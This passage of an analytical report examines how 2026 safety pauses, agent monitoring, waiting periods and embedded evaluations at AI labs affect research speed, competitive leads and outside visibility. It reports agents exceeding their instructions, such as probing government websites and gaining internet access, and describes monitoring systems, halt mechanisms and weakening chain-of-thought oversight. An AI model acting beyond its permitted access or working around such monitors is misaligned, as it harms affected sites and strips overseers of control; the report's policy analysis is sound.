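| July to August | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | To strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring |
| 7 August | Allowed its Astra model to run only in higher-security environments | Early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks |
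| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |

During training, models run code in containers, which keep a program separate from the rest of the computer. Closing the service therefore interrupted a lot of work at once. OpenAI reported that the computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

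OpenAI restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then checked each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, and a significant number of Astra workloads were waiting to move to the new environments. The company moved safety work first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that it had also shifted resources towards safety.

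In September OpenAI disclosed that agents had gone beyond their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It then paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Much of an agent's usefulness on long research tasks comes from its persistence, so this trade-off probably affects research as well as sales.

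### Where the computing power went

OpenAI published detailed numbers for only one of these restrictions. In the week after 7 August, the computing power it gave to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%. The amount for other model classes rose 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

These figures are enough to work out how large a part Astra played. Call the computing power for Astra-class work A and the amount for other models B. The rise in B equalled 85% of the fall in A:

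0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class work's share of the total fell from about a quarter before the restriction to about a tenth a week later, while the total fell by only about 2%.

Researchers who could not use Astra found other experiments to run, so the chips stayed in use. OpenAI says staff described the same thing. The July shutdown had a very different effect because it closed a service that many kinds of training depended on, leaving researchers with few other uses for the chips. A restriction's effect on chip use seems to depend less on how strict it is than on whether researchers can still do other work. A rule that applied equally to every capable model would probably leave more chips unused than the August rule did.

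The 85% figure doesn't show how much progress OpenAI lost. A chip that moves from the best model to an older one is still busy, but its results may be worth less. The loss depends on the difference in value, which nobody has measured. If the two kinds of work had these relative values, the restriction would have cost:

| Value of Astra work, per unit of computing power, compared with other work | Reinforcement learning lost that week |
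|---|---|
| The same | 2% |
| Twice as much | 14% |
| Five times as much | 31% |

Each week of the restriction would set work back by anywhere from a few hours to about two days. Even at two days a week, the total delay would be modest if the restriction lasted only a few weeks.

The 59.2% fall also started from a level that the July restrictions had already changed. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the Astra computing power went to runs that tested safety and security improvements, so the fall may partly reflect less safety testing rather than less work on a better model. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, not pre-training or the chips that ran coding agents.

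Two other signs suggest that research continued at a good pace. OpenAI's experiments per researcher reached a record in August, the month of the Astra restrictions, and the median researcher's use of agents roughly quadrupled between August and October, despite the September pause. But small tests count as much as large ones in the experiment figure, and researchers may have run many small ones because the largest run was on hold.

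Benchmark scores are too noisy for outsiders to see the effect of a two-week pause. Comparing OpenAI with a company that did not pause would have the same problem. Anthropic might have been such a company for part of the summer, since it said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

### What Anthropic restricted

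Anthropic changed its position within weeks, announcing temporary changes to its own pace in early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that they were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some sites run by US government agencies. The company called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Unlike OpenAI, it published no figures for the effect on its research. The suspension probably slowed research less than a pause in training would have, since researchers could still run any test that did not need the live web. It did limit tests of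 how well an agent works online, because a copy of the web never exactly matches the real one.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January or later. Anthropic wants to use the time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, which could last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January (CyberScoop, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

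The other measure is a waiting period, which Anthropic calls an experiment. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Unusually, the restriction ends after a fixed time and requires no approval. It applies only to the newest model, so researchers can keep using the previous one.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference to projects such as alignment and security, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. In a reply to StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the user RogerDearnaley argued that this and other costly steps made the announcement more than a delay.

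The staff moves may turn out to slow research the most. If the 100 people were a tenth of those who work on making models more capable, then by Greenblatt's rule, with compute unchanged, research would go at 0.9^0.55, or about 94%, of its former speed while they were away. Over six months, that would mean losing about ten days of progress. The tenth is a guess, since Anthropic has not said how many people work on capabilities. The people who moved may also produce tools that help everyone.

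### Six weeks or three days?

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

Amodei's number is about when one model starts training, while Lifland's is an estimate of when AI reaches a dangerous level. Research continues during the delay, so a model that starts training in January can use better methods than one that would have started in November. The people and chips intended for the run can do other work, as OpenAI's chips did in August. The company's main loss is that its agents are less capable for a while than they would otherwise have been. Losing two or three days out of 42 is equivalent to research running 5% to 7% slower for six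 weeks.

Lifland's estimate depends on at least three assumptions:

- Research continues at nearly full strength during the delay. A company that stopped its experiments as well would lose much more.
- Better methods can make up for a late start. If progress depends more on the size of training runs than the model allows, the delay costs more.
- AI will soon automate research anyway. The project's forecasters think AI that can replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down.

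In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved the forecast behind the last assumption much earlier after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Before that, even the most bullish of them had given the forecast event only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Since one new piece of evidence can shift the forecast that much, the model can't reliably distinguish a delay of two days from a delay of a week. Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The conclusion that the effect is much smaller than six weeks is more robust, because it follows from research continuing.

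Lifland expects more from the waiting period than from the pre-training delay, as long as Anthropic keeps it up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Amodei has proposed that the law should require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, so both analyses also looked at longer periods:

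| Control | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training delay of six weeks, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| Wait of 14 days, every time | AI that can replace a company's human researchers | About 2 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days, every time | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 14 days, every time | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| Wait of 60 days, every time | Superintelligence | 126 days |

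When researchers have to wait to use a new model, the wait delays superintelligence by more than twice its own length. In the meantime they use slightly older agents, which make slightly slower progress, so the next model also arrives later and the losses build up. But they build up slowly, because the older model is only a little behind the new one.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, and six such waits add up to 84 days. The model's lower figure of 37 days is more plausible for one company's policy, because adding up the waits would be right only if research stopped completely during each one.

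Even 37 days may be too high for Anthropic. The estimates for the longer wait assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, an assumption Lifland calls generous, and the estimates for 14 days appear to do the same. Anthropic has promised to wait only after training models that advance the frontier. If it improves a model in many small steps, it will have to decide which of them count as advancing the frontier.

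### Steady savings and sudden stops

A developer that gives its agents more freedom saves a little time every day but can lose much of that time at once in an incident. In the earlier example, the lightly gated developer did research 10% to 20% faster than its careful rival when both had equal chips, depending on how well labour can replace compute. As a rough estimate, incidents would have to stop all its research for about 33 days a year to cancel a 10% advantage, or about 61 days to cancel a 20% advantage.

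OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all research. If light gating had given OpenAI an advantage of this size, the pauses alone would probably not have erased it. But teams also had to rebuild their workflows, the largest planned run was delayed by more than two weeks, and a finished model missed its release.

The advantage would also have to come from the same choices that led to the incidents, and that connection is weak. A company can let agents work for days without human approval in an isolated environment, or have a person approve every plan and still leave a shared service badly protected. The July and September incidents are therefore stronger evidence for containing agents than for having people review each step.

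The controls OpenAI adopted fit this view, as most don't add routine human approvals. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt (日本時事新聞, 2026, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*). The fast stop should make later incidents less disruptive, because the company can halt one job instead of closing a whole service, as it once did.

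Its monitoring starts with small detectors that check a model's internal activity as it writes each token and pass anything suspicious to more compute-intensive automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the work. The work continues in the meantime, whereas it would stop at an ordinary human approval gate, so a false alarm that the teams resolve in time takes some of their attention but doesn't delay the research.

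The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. If it covered all of OpenAI's research computing, the company could do only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much with the same chips. By Greenblatt's rule, research would slow to 0.83^0.45, or about 92%, of its former speed. Over a year, the loss would be about 29 days, slightly more than from the two pauses. The actual loss is smaller because the monitoring covers only part of the work. If it covered half, the loss would be about 15 days.

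Monitoring does not clearly save more time than it takes, and it did not prevent OpenAI from pausing again in September, about a month after announcing the new system. The better argument for standing controls is that agents can harm people outside the company, as they did at Hugging Face, and that a serious enough incident could lead to a much longer pause than the company would choose.

Controls probably disrupt work less when a company builds them before it needs them. OpenAI had to move its workloads one at a time while researchers waited to use them. Anthropic scheduled its November delay before the training run began, so it could plan other work for the people and chips involved. But no company has published how much time or money it spent building controls in advance, and the two cases differ in too many other ways to estimate how much building early helps. A company that builds early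 also has to guess which protections future models will need.

OpenAI has also proposed a gate that would require human judgement. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require. Frontier runs would be a sensible place for people to spend their time, because there are few of them and each ties up a large number of chips. A week of review before a run that lasts months causes far less delay than a week of waiting at every experiment.

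Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects progress to be increasingly "bottlenecked by confidence in monitoring", according to Kahn. If so, a developer with better monitoring could safely run its agents faster than one that has to stop and check. But one of the main monitoring methods, reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works (its chain of thought), is getting less reliable, because newer models can manipulate that text or finish some complex tasks without writing any. Unless developers find a replacement, each new model will take more computing power or human time to monitor with the same confidence.

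## Does faster research widen a developer's lead?

Doing research faster than its rivals adds to a developer's lead, but the rivals reduce that lead by learning from the developer's work. The lead grows only while the first effect is larger than the second.

### What widens a gap

A developer can use its best model before anybody else. OpenAI was already running Astra-class models on 20 July 2026 and announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so it had some version of the model at least six weeks before its customers did. Mink, in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, adds that staff who have learned how to assign tasks and when to step in may keep a practical head start even after the release. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.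 These dates are incomplete evidence because neither company has published when its own staff first used each model.

Better models are also better at research. Code output per person at Anthropic rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level between late 2025 and mid-2026. By Kwa's method, this means researcher uplift rose from about 1.6 to 2.8. By Greenblatt's rule, that makes research about 1.4 times as fast if chips are unchanged. A developer whose agents were six months better than a rival's might do research 40% faster, and one whose agents were six weeks better about 8% faster. These figures are probably too high, because staff also got better at using agents over those months.

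A better model also earns more money, which buys more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. An advantage in chips may last longer than one in ideas, because rivals can't copy a data centre the way they can copy a method, but it also takes longer to build. Todd found that the price of renting chips had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year, so each dollar of revenue bought less computing power. Much of Anthropic's capacity is still on order. Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, estimated that more than 20% of the TPUs Google ships between mid-2026 and the end of 2027 will go directly to Anthropic, one of its main competitors.

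### What closes it

Developers sell the agents they use. Once a developer releases a model, a rival's engineers can work with it too. The rival can also train its own model on the released model's answers, a technique called distillation that developers try to prevent. The leader then keeps only the advantage of what it has not yet released.

Staff take methods with them when they change companies. The head of OpenAI's Codex spent nine years at Google before he moved in July 2024. In August 2026 Jeff Dean left Google with three other senior researchers to start a new company. Kan and colleagues count these departures as losses for Google, and some of what those people know will now help its competitors.

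A follower also doesn't have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. If one idea in ten works, the leader runs about ten tests to find it, while a follower who hears which one worked runs only one. Even learning that a general approach works can save a lot of computing power. OpenAI previewed o1, which made reasoning models famous, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 four months later. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, R1 rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

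Imitation can be slower. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 came from reinforcement learning methods OpenAI had already used, then Anthropic, one of the best-funded developers, took more than a year to benefit fully from a rival's idea.

### An invented gap that stops growing

Suppose developers A and B start level, and A then gains one extra year of progress on B every year. Suppose also that imitation closes half of any gap every six months. If the gap is measured in months of progress at B's own pace, then each month:

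change in gap = s − k × gap

Here s is the ground A gains each month, which is 1, and k is the share of the gap that imitation closes each month. If imitation alone would halve the gap every six months, k is ln 2 / 6, or about 0.116. The gap grows quickly at first, when B has little to copy, and reaches 4.3 months after half a year and 6.5 after a year. Growth slows as B has more to copy, and the gap settles at s / k, or about 8.7 months, where imitation offsets A's monthly gain.

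The settled gap depends equally on A's advantage in speed and on how quickly B imitates:

| Time for imitation to close half the gap | Settled gap if A gains 12 months a year | Settled gap if A gains 2.4 months a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.3 months | 0.9 months |
| 6 months | 8.7 months | 1.7 months |
| 12 months | 17 months | 3.5 months |
| 24 months | 35 months | 6.9 months |

The last column is more realistic for light gating because it matches the 20% advantage over a careful rival in the earlier example. If rivals take six months to imitate an advance, having fewer human gates would give a developer a lead of less than two months.

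Once the gap has settled, B improves as fast as A because half of B's progress comes from copying. Anyone comparing their benchmark scores would see both improving at the same rate and might conclude that A's research was no faster. The gap also looks shorter in calendar time because A is moving at twice B's unaided pace, so A was at B's present level only 4.3 months ago.

If A's advantage keeps growing, the gap never levels off. If the gap starts at 8.7 months and the ground A gains each month doubles every year, the gap reaches about 12 months after one year, 23 after two and 46 after three.

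A lead can also reinforce itself, because the developer that is ahead has better agents. If imitation closes half the gap every six months, a six-month lead would have to make A's research about 70% faster than B's for the gap to keep growing on its own. The estimate above was 40%, which would roughly double a gap that had some other cause but wouldn't make it grow without end. If imitation took a year to close half the gap, however, the threshold would fall to 35%, and A's lead would keep growing. Forecasts of a lasting lead therefore depend as much on how fast methods spread as on how good the agents are, and the six-month figure for imitation is invented.

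### How far apart the developers have been

Epoch AI's index is the longest public record of the gaps between developers. The table uses the best standard model each company had released by each date, leaving out OpenAI's more expensive Pro versions. The scores up to March come from Epoch AI, and the October scores come from Mantell and Stewart.

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | First to third |
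|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 144.7 | 150.0 | 146.7 | 5.3 |
| December 2025 | 149.9 | 153.7 | 153.5 | 3.8 |
| March 2026 | 155.3 | 156.1 | 156.6 | 1.3 |
| October 2026 | 169 | 169 | 166 | 3 |

The best score rose by about two points a month between February and September 2026. At that rate, a three-point gap is about six weeks of progress, and the three companies were less than a month apart in March. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, and it scored 174, five points above the previous record. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that this was higher than the recent trend predicted, but "just one data point". The previous record holder, GPT-6 Astra, was two months older, and two months of ordinary progress would account for about four of the five points.

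Differences this small are hard to trust. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Astra a score of 166 in September. By October the score was 169, a revision as large as most of the gaps in the table. Lee also found that Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, which probably matters more than mathematics for automating AI research.

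The lead has shrunk quickly on another index, published by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. In mid-June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was five points ahead of OpenAI's best model, although customers could not use Fable 5 at the time (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A month later, OpenAI's new model was one point behind the leader, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was three points behind.

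Changing the tests can alter the measured gap between models more than months of research. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index on 30 September. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests, so that 60% of the index relied on private questions or answers, and the two models scored 50 and 57 respectively. On the same day, the gap between the best model and the best one from the open-weight developers, which let anyone download their models, grew from 3 points to 12.

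Open-weight developers are useful to study because they have fewer chips and depend more on methods that others have found. Epoch AI estimated that their models were about three months behind the best closed ones in October 2025 and four months behind in early 2026. Mantell and Stewart put the lag at six to seven months on cybersecurity tests in October 2026. That last figure covers a single skill, so these estimates don't establish that the gap is widening. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which suggests that some developers tune their models to the public tests. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Open-weight developers seem to have stayed less than a year behind, but they have not been catching up.

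Rivals have sped up at about the same time as Anthropic, though perhaps by less. METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included every developer's models. Between the end of September and mid-November 2026, all three leading companies released models that scored at least five points higher than their predecessors on Artificial Analysis' index. This doesn't settle much because, as the worked example shows, rivals would speed up together if each had good agents of its own, but also if one company had good agents and the rest copied its results.

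### Google's fall and return

A head start in automated research does not seem to have given Google a lasting lead. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula was already running in Google's data centres in 2024, a year or more before other developers reported much use of agents in research.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro topped Artificial Analysis' index when it came out in February 2026, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. But Google released no model above its cheaper Flash class for the next seven months, and by August it had fallen to eighth or ninth place, depending on how one counts. Kan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, blamed slow decision-making, the loss of senior staff and the sale of chips to competitors. They concluded that Google's odds of reaching the frontier again "have dropped to zero".

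Less than twelve weeks later, Google ranked first. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three developers again at the end of September, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first on 28 October. Google stayed first for about two weeks. By 18 November, Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, was third with a score of 61, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, and GPT-6.2 Astra had about 62. SemiAnalysis' *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) called Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

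AlphaEvolve clearly didn't keep Google ahead. That is only weak evidence that automated research in general doesn't widen a developer's lead, because AlphaEvolve's published gains for Gemini were only about 1%, and it can't do the work of a general coding agent. Artificial Analysis notes that Google has historically done badly on coding agents, so its researchers may have had worse tools than Anthropic's for most of the year.

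Google's return is better evidence that large gaps can close quickly. Its best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 157 in early September to 166 with Argon, which cut its deficit from 12 points to 3. Part of that deficit existed only because Google had gone so long without releasing a large model, and its unreleased models may have been closer. Google also makes its own chips, and a company without them might not have recovered. But the episode shows that one bad half-year is an unreliable guide to a developer's prospects.

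### Forecasts of a decisive lead

Some forecasters expect one developer to eventually get so far ahead that no rival could challenge it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company that keeps its best agents for itself and uses them to speed up its research until it builds superintelligence. Even in that scenario, a Chinese competitor stays close for a time by stealing one of the company's models.

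Eth and Davidson's software feedback loop could produce this scenario. If the loop sustained itself, A's speed advantage would keep growing and the gap would never settle. Recent evidence has made this look nearer. Mowshowitz puts METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to say whether progress was accelerating, but he has since extrapolated Anthropic's automation index. On that trend, Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

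One reason to expect short leads is that no developer stayed clearly ahead for long in 2025 and 2026. Todd adds in an essay from the spring that a company that appears to be pulling ahead may be catching up, or may have done one unusually large training run. Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large, and Anthropic can't make its models five times as large every few months. Scarce chips would also slow a leader whose agents needed more compute for experiments than it had.

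Leads appear to have been short so far, but this is a poor guide to what happens once agents do most of the research. METR thought AI had become the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration only by October 2026, and nearly all of the measured gaps date from before then.

The two sides may also mean different things by a short lead. Suppose A's research became ten times as fast as B's, while imitation still closed half the gap every six months. The gap would settle at 78 months of progress at B's own pace, yet A would have been at B's level less than eight months earlier. A rival "eight months behind" could then face a leader with capabilities the rival would have needed six and a half years to develop alone. A follower is also unlikely to close half of such a large gap in six months, since it would need the chips to train the models as well as the methods.

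Scores on a fixed set of tests would help show which view is right. If leads are short, different developers should keep taking first place, and the gap should stay at a few months of progress. If a decisive lead is forming, one developer should stay first through several rounds of releases, and its margin should grow each time even though its rivals are also speeding up. A single strong release, such as Fable 5.2, is consistent with either view.

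Evidence from inside the companies would show a change sooner. The most important measure is the time between internal use and release, because rivals can't buy a model that its developer hasn't released. Developers could also compare how much researchers get done with the newest internal model and with the best public one. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period offers a simple first test. If the pace of useful experiments hardly changes when the company's capabilities researchers switch to the new model, a few weeks of private access is worth little.

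## Can rivals see how fast a developer is moving?

Rivals have to wait for a release to see how much a developer's models have improved. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, gave an early description of this problem in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025). They warned that a company could use its most advanced models internally to automate its research, and that progress previously visible through public releases might then speed up out of public view.

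Suppose a developer's benchmark scores have risen by 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's old pace, and the pace then doubles. Each month, the developer's scores rise 1.25 points further above the old trend. A single model's score is uncertain by about six points, so it takes about five months for the best internal model to score clearly above that trend. If the company releases models two months after its staff get them, outsiders see that model in the seventh month. By then the developer is almost nine points above its old trend, or seven months ahead of what rivals would have expected.

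In METR's assessment of Anthropic, a small part of the measured acceleration appeared only when METR included the newest unreleased models. Those models affected the shape of the trend more than the size of the acceleration. A rival looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had made one jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and would now return to its old pace.

Brinsa adds that once a model helps build its successor, the delay before the public hears of the model is also the only time when outside oversight could affect the successor. If models arrive faster, this period gets shorter.

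Rivals have a harder time seeing whether people approve a developer's experiments than how fast it is moving, because no benchmark measures human approval. Two developers could release equally good models in the same week even if people reviewed every training run at one and hardly any at the other. Anthropic has published how often its automatic monitor blocks an agent, but no developer has published how many human approvals its research still requires.

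### Signals from outside

Rivals can also look at release dates, but these can mislead them about the pace of research. Google released no model above its cheaper Flash class for seven months, then four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks. It must have been working on Gemini 4 during the gap. Safety decisions affect release dates too. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, so a rival counting releases would have underestimated what OpenAI could already build.

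Revenue is easier to follow, but it mostly measures what customers will pay for. Todd found that the combined revenue of the leading developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration came from faster-growing companies making up more of the total. If one company earns 10 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows about 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth has sped up.

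Rivals that track a developer's purchases of computing power can miss an acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration, so a rival watching only Anthropic's chip orders would probably not have noticed it. Chip orders also don't show whether the chips will train models, run agents or serve customers.

Job advertisements are ambiguous for a different reason. Agents make each researcher more productive, which is a reason to hire more researchers, but they also do work the company would otherwise hire people to do. A sudden fall in advertisements might therefore mean automation is going very well, or that the company is short of money.

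People who change employers know far more than a job advertisement reveals, but their knowledge starts to go out of date the day they leave, and it does so faster if the old employer is speeding up. Departures can also mislead rivals. SemiAnalysis cited Google's loss of senior staff as one reason Google would not return to the frontier, less than twelve weeks before Google ranked first.

Leaks have a similar weakness. Leaked information indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. This was useful, but it encouraged the idea of a one-time jump from a bigger model and did not show how much of the research was done by agents.

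Securities filings are the most reliable of these signals, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. Anthropic disclosed in a November filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. But companies write these warnings in broad terms to protect themselves, and Anthropic based its statement on expected progress. Filings from Alphabet, Google's parent company, also cover businesses such as search and advertising, so they contain much less about the pace of one laboratory.

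Together, these signals might show that a developer is growing quickly and has plenty of chips. They would not distinguish a developer with better agents from one with more staff, or show how many human approval steps it had removed.

### The argument over Anthropic's redactions

METR could have answered many of these questions in its assessment if Anthropic had not redacted most of the best evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

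On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. Her letter did not offer a private briefing. In the United States, Mowshowitz has backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He also praised the company for allowing the investigation, and would accept the redactions if the investigation depended on them.

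Anthropic's reason for the redactions, that the details could "accelerate other AI developers", is stronger for some of the material than for the rest. A detailed account of the remaining bottlenecks would show a rival where to put its people and chips. An estimate of how quickly Anthropic's methods are improving, which METR also could not publish, would help much less because it wouldn't explain how to improve those methods. It might persuade a rival to spend more, but METR's public finding of a rough doubling could already do that. The redactions also suit Anthropic commercially, as White's letter acknowledges, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed.

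Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, though it could have redacted any of it or vetoed it. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR. They relied only on the internal version of the report, whereas the later assessment used training data, forecasts and staff interviews. An evaluator who sees more has more that could be redacted, so greater access does not automatically give the public more evidence.

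Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) objected to relying on evaluators' judgement in this way in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She argued that the science of losing control of AI is so new that auditors have few settled claims to verify. Researchers have to develop the methods first, and they can't do that together if the evidence stays private. Much the same is true of research speed. METR got very different answers when it fitted its data in different ways, and outside statisticians might have helped to choose between them.

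### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to let independent evaluators work on their premises, with access to systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares these "embedded assessments" to on-site inspections of banks and nuclear plants. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the second, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

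Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a longer arrangement with METR in October. The company's stated reason was that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as compute and training details, is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

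In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay matters more for findings about research speed than for most others, because measurements of a fast-moving company soon go out of date.

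METR now has staff with access at two of the industry's fiercest competitors. It is therefore better placed than anyone else to compare their speed, but a careless remark would also be unusually damaging. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off-site, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

However, their recommendations would not necessarily produce the comparison. They want assessors to examine how agents are monitored and restricted, and whether models are aligned. All three help show whether light gating is safe, but not how much it speeds up research. They mention checking whether companies keep promises about their pace only as a possible extension.

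Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction was material to the conclusions. Current practice varies, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. This close partnership may make it harder for Accenture to show that it is independent.

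### What the rules require

Lawmakers have started to ask developers about internal use, but mainly about its dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using their own models internally. These developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so rivals and the public can't use that law to obtain them.

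New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and draws heavily on the Californian law, requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. These reports might reveal that an agent had escaped its restrictions, but they would reveal little about how fast research was moving.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, including how they have used the model to develop other models. The report is confidential, so rivals can't see it. It is also due around the time the model goes on the European market, after the most important period of internal use.

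Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules, according to Charnock and colleagues. In the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by the end of January.

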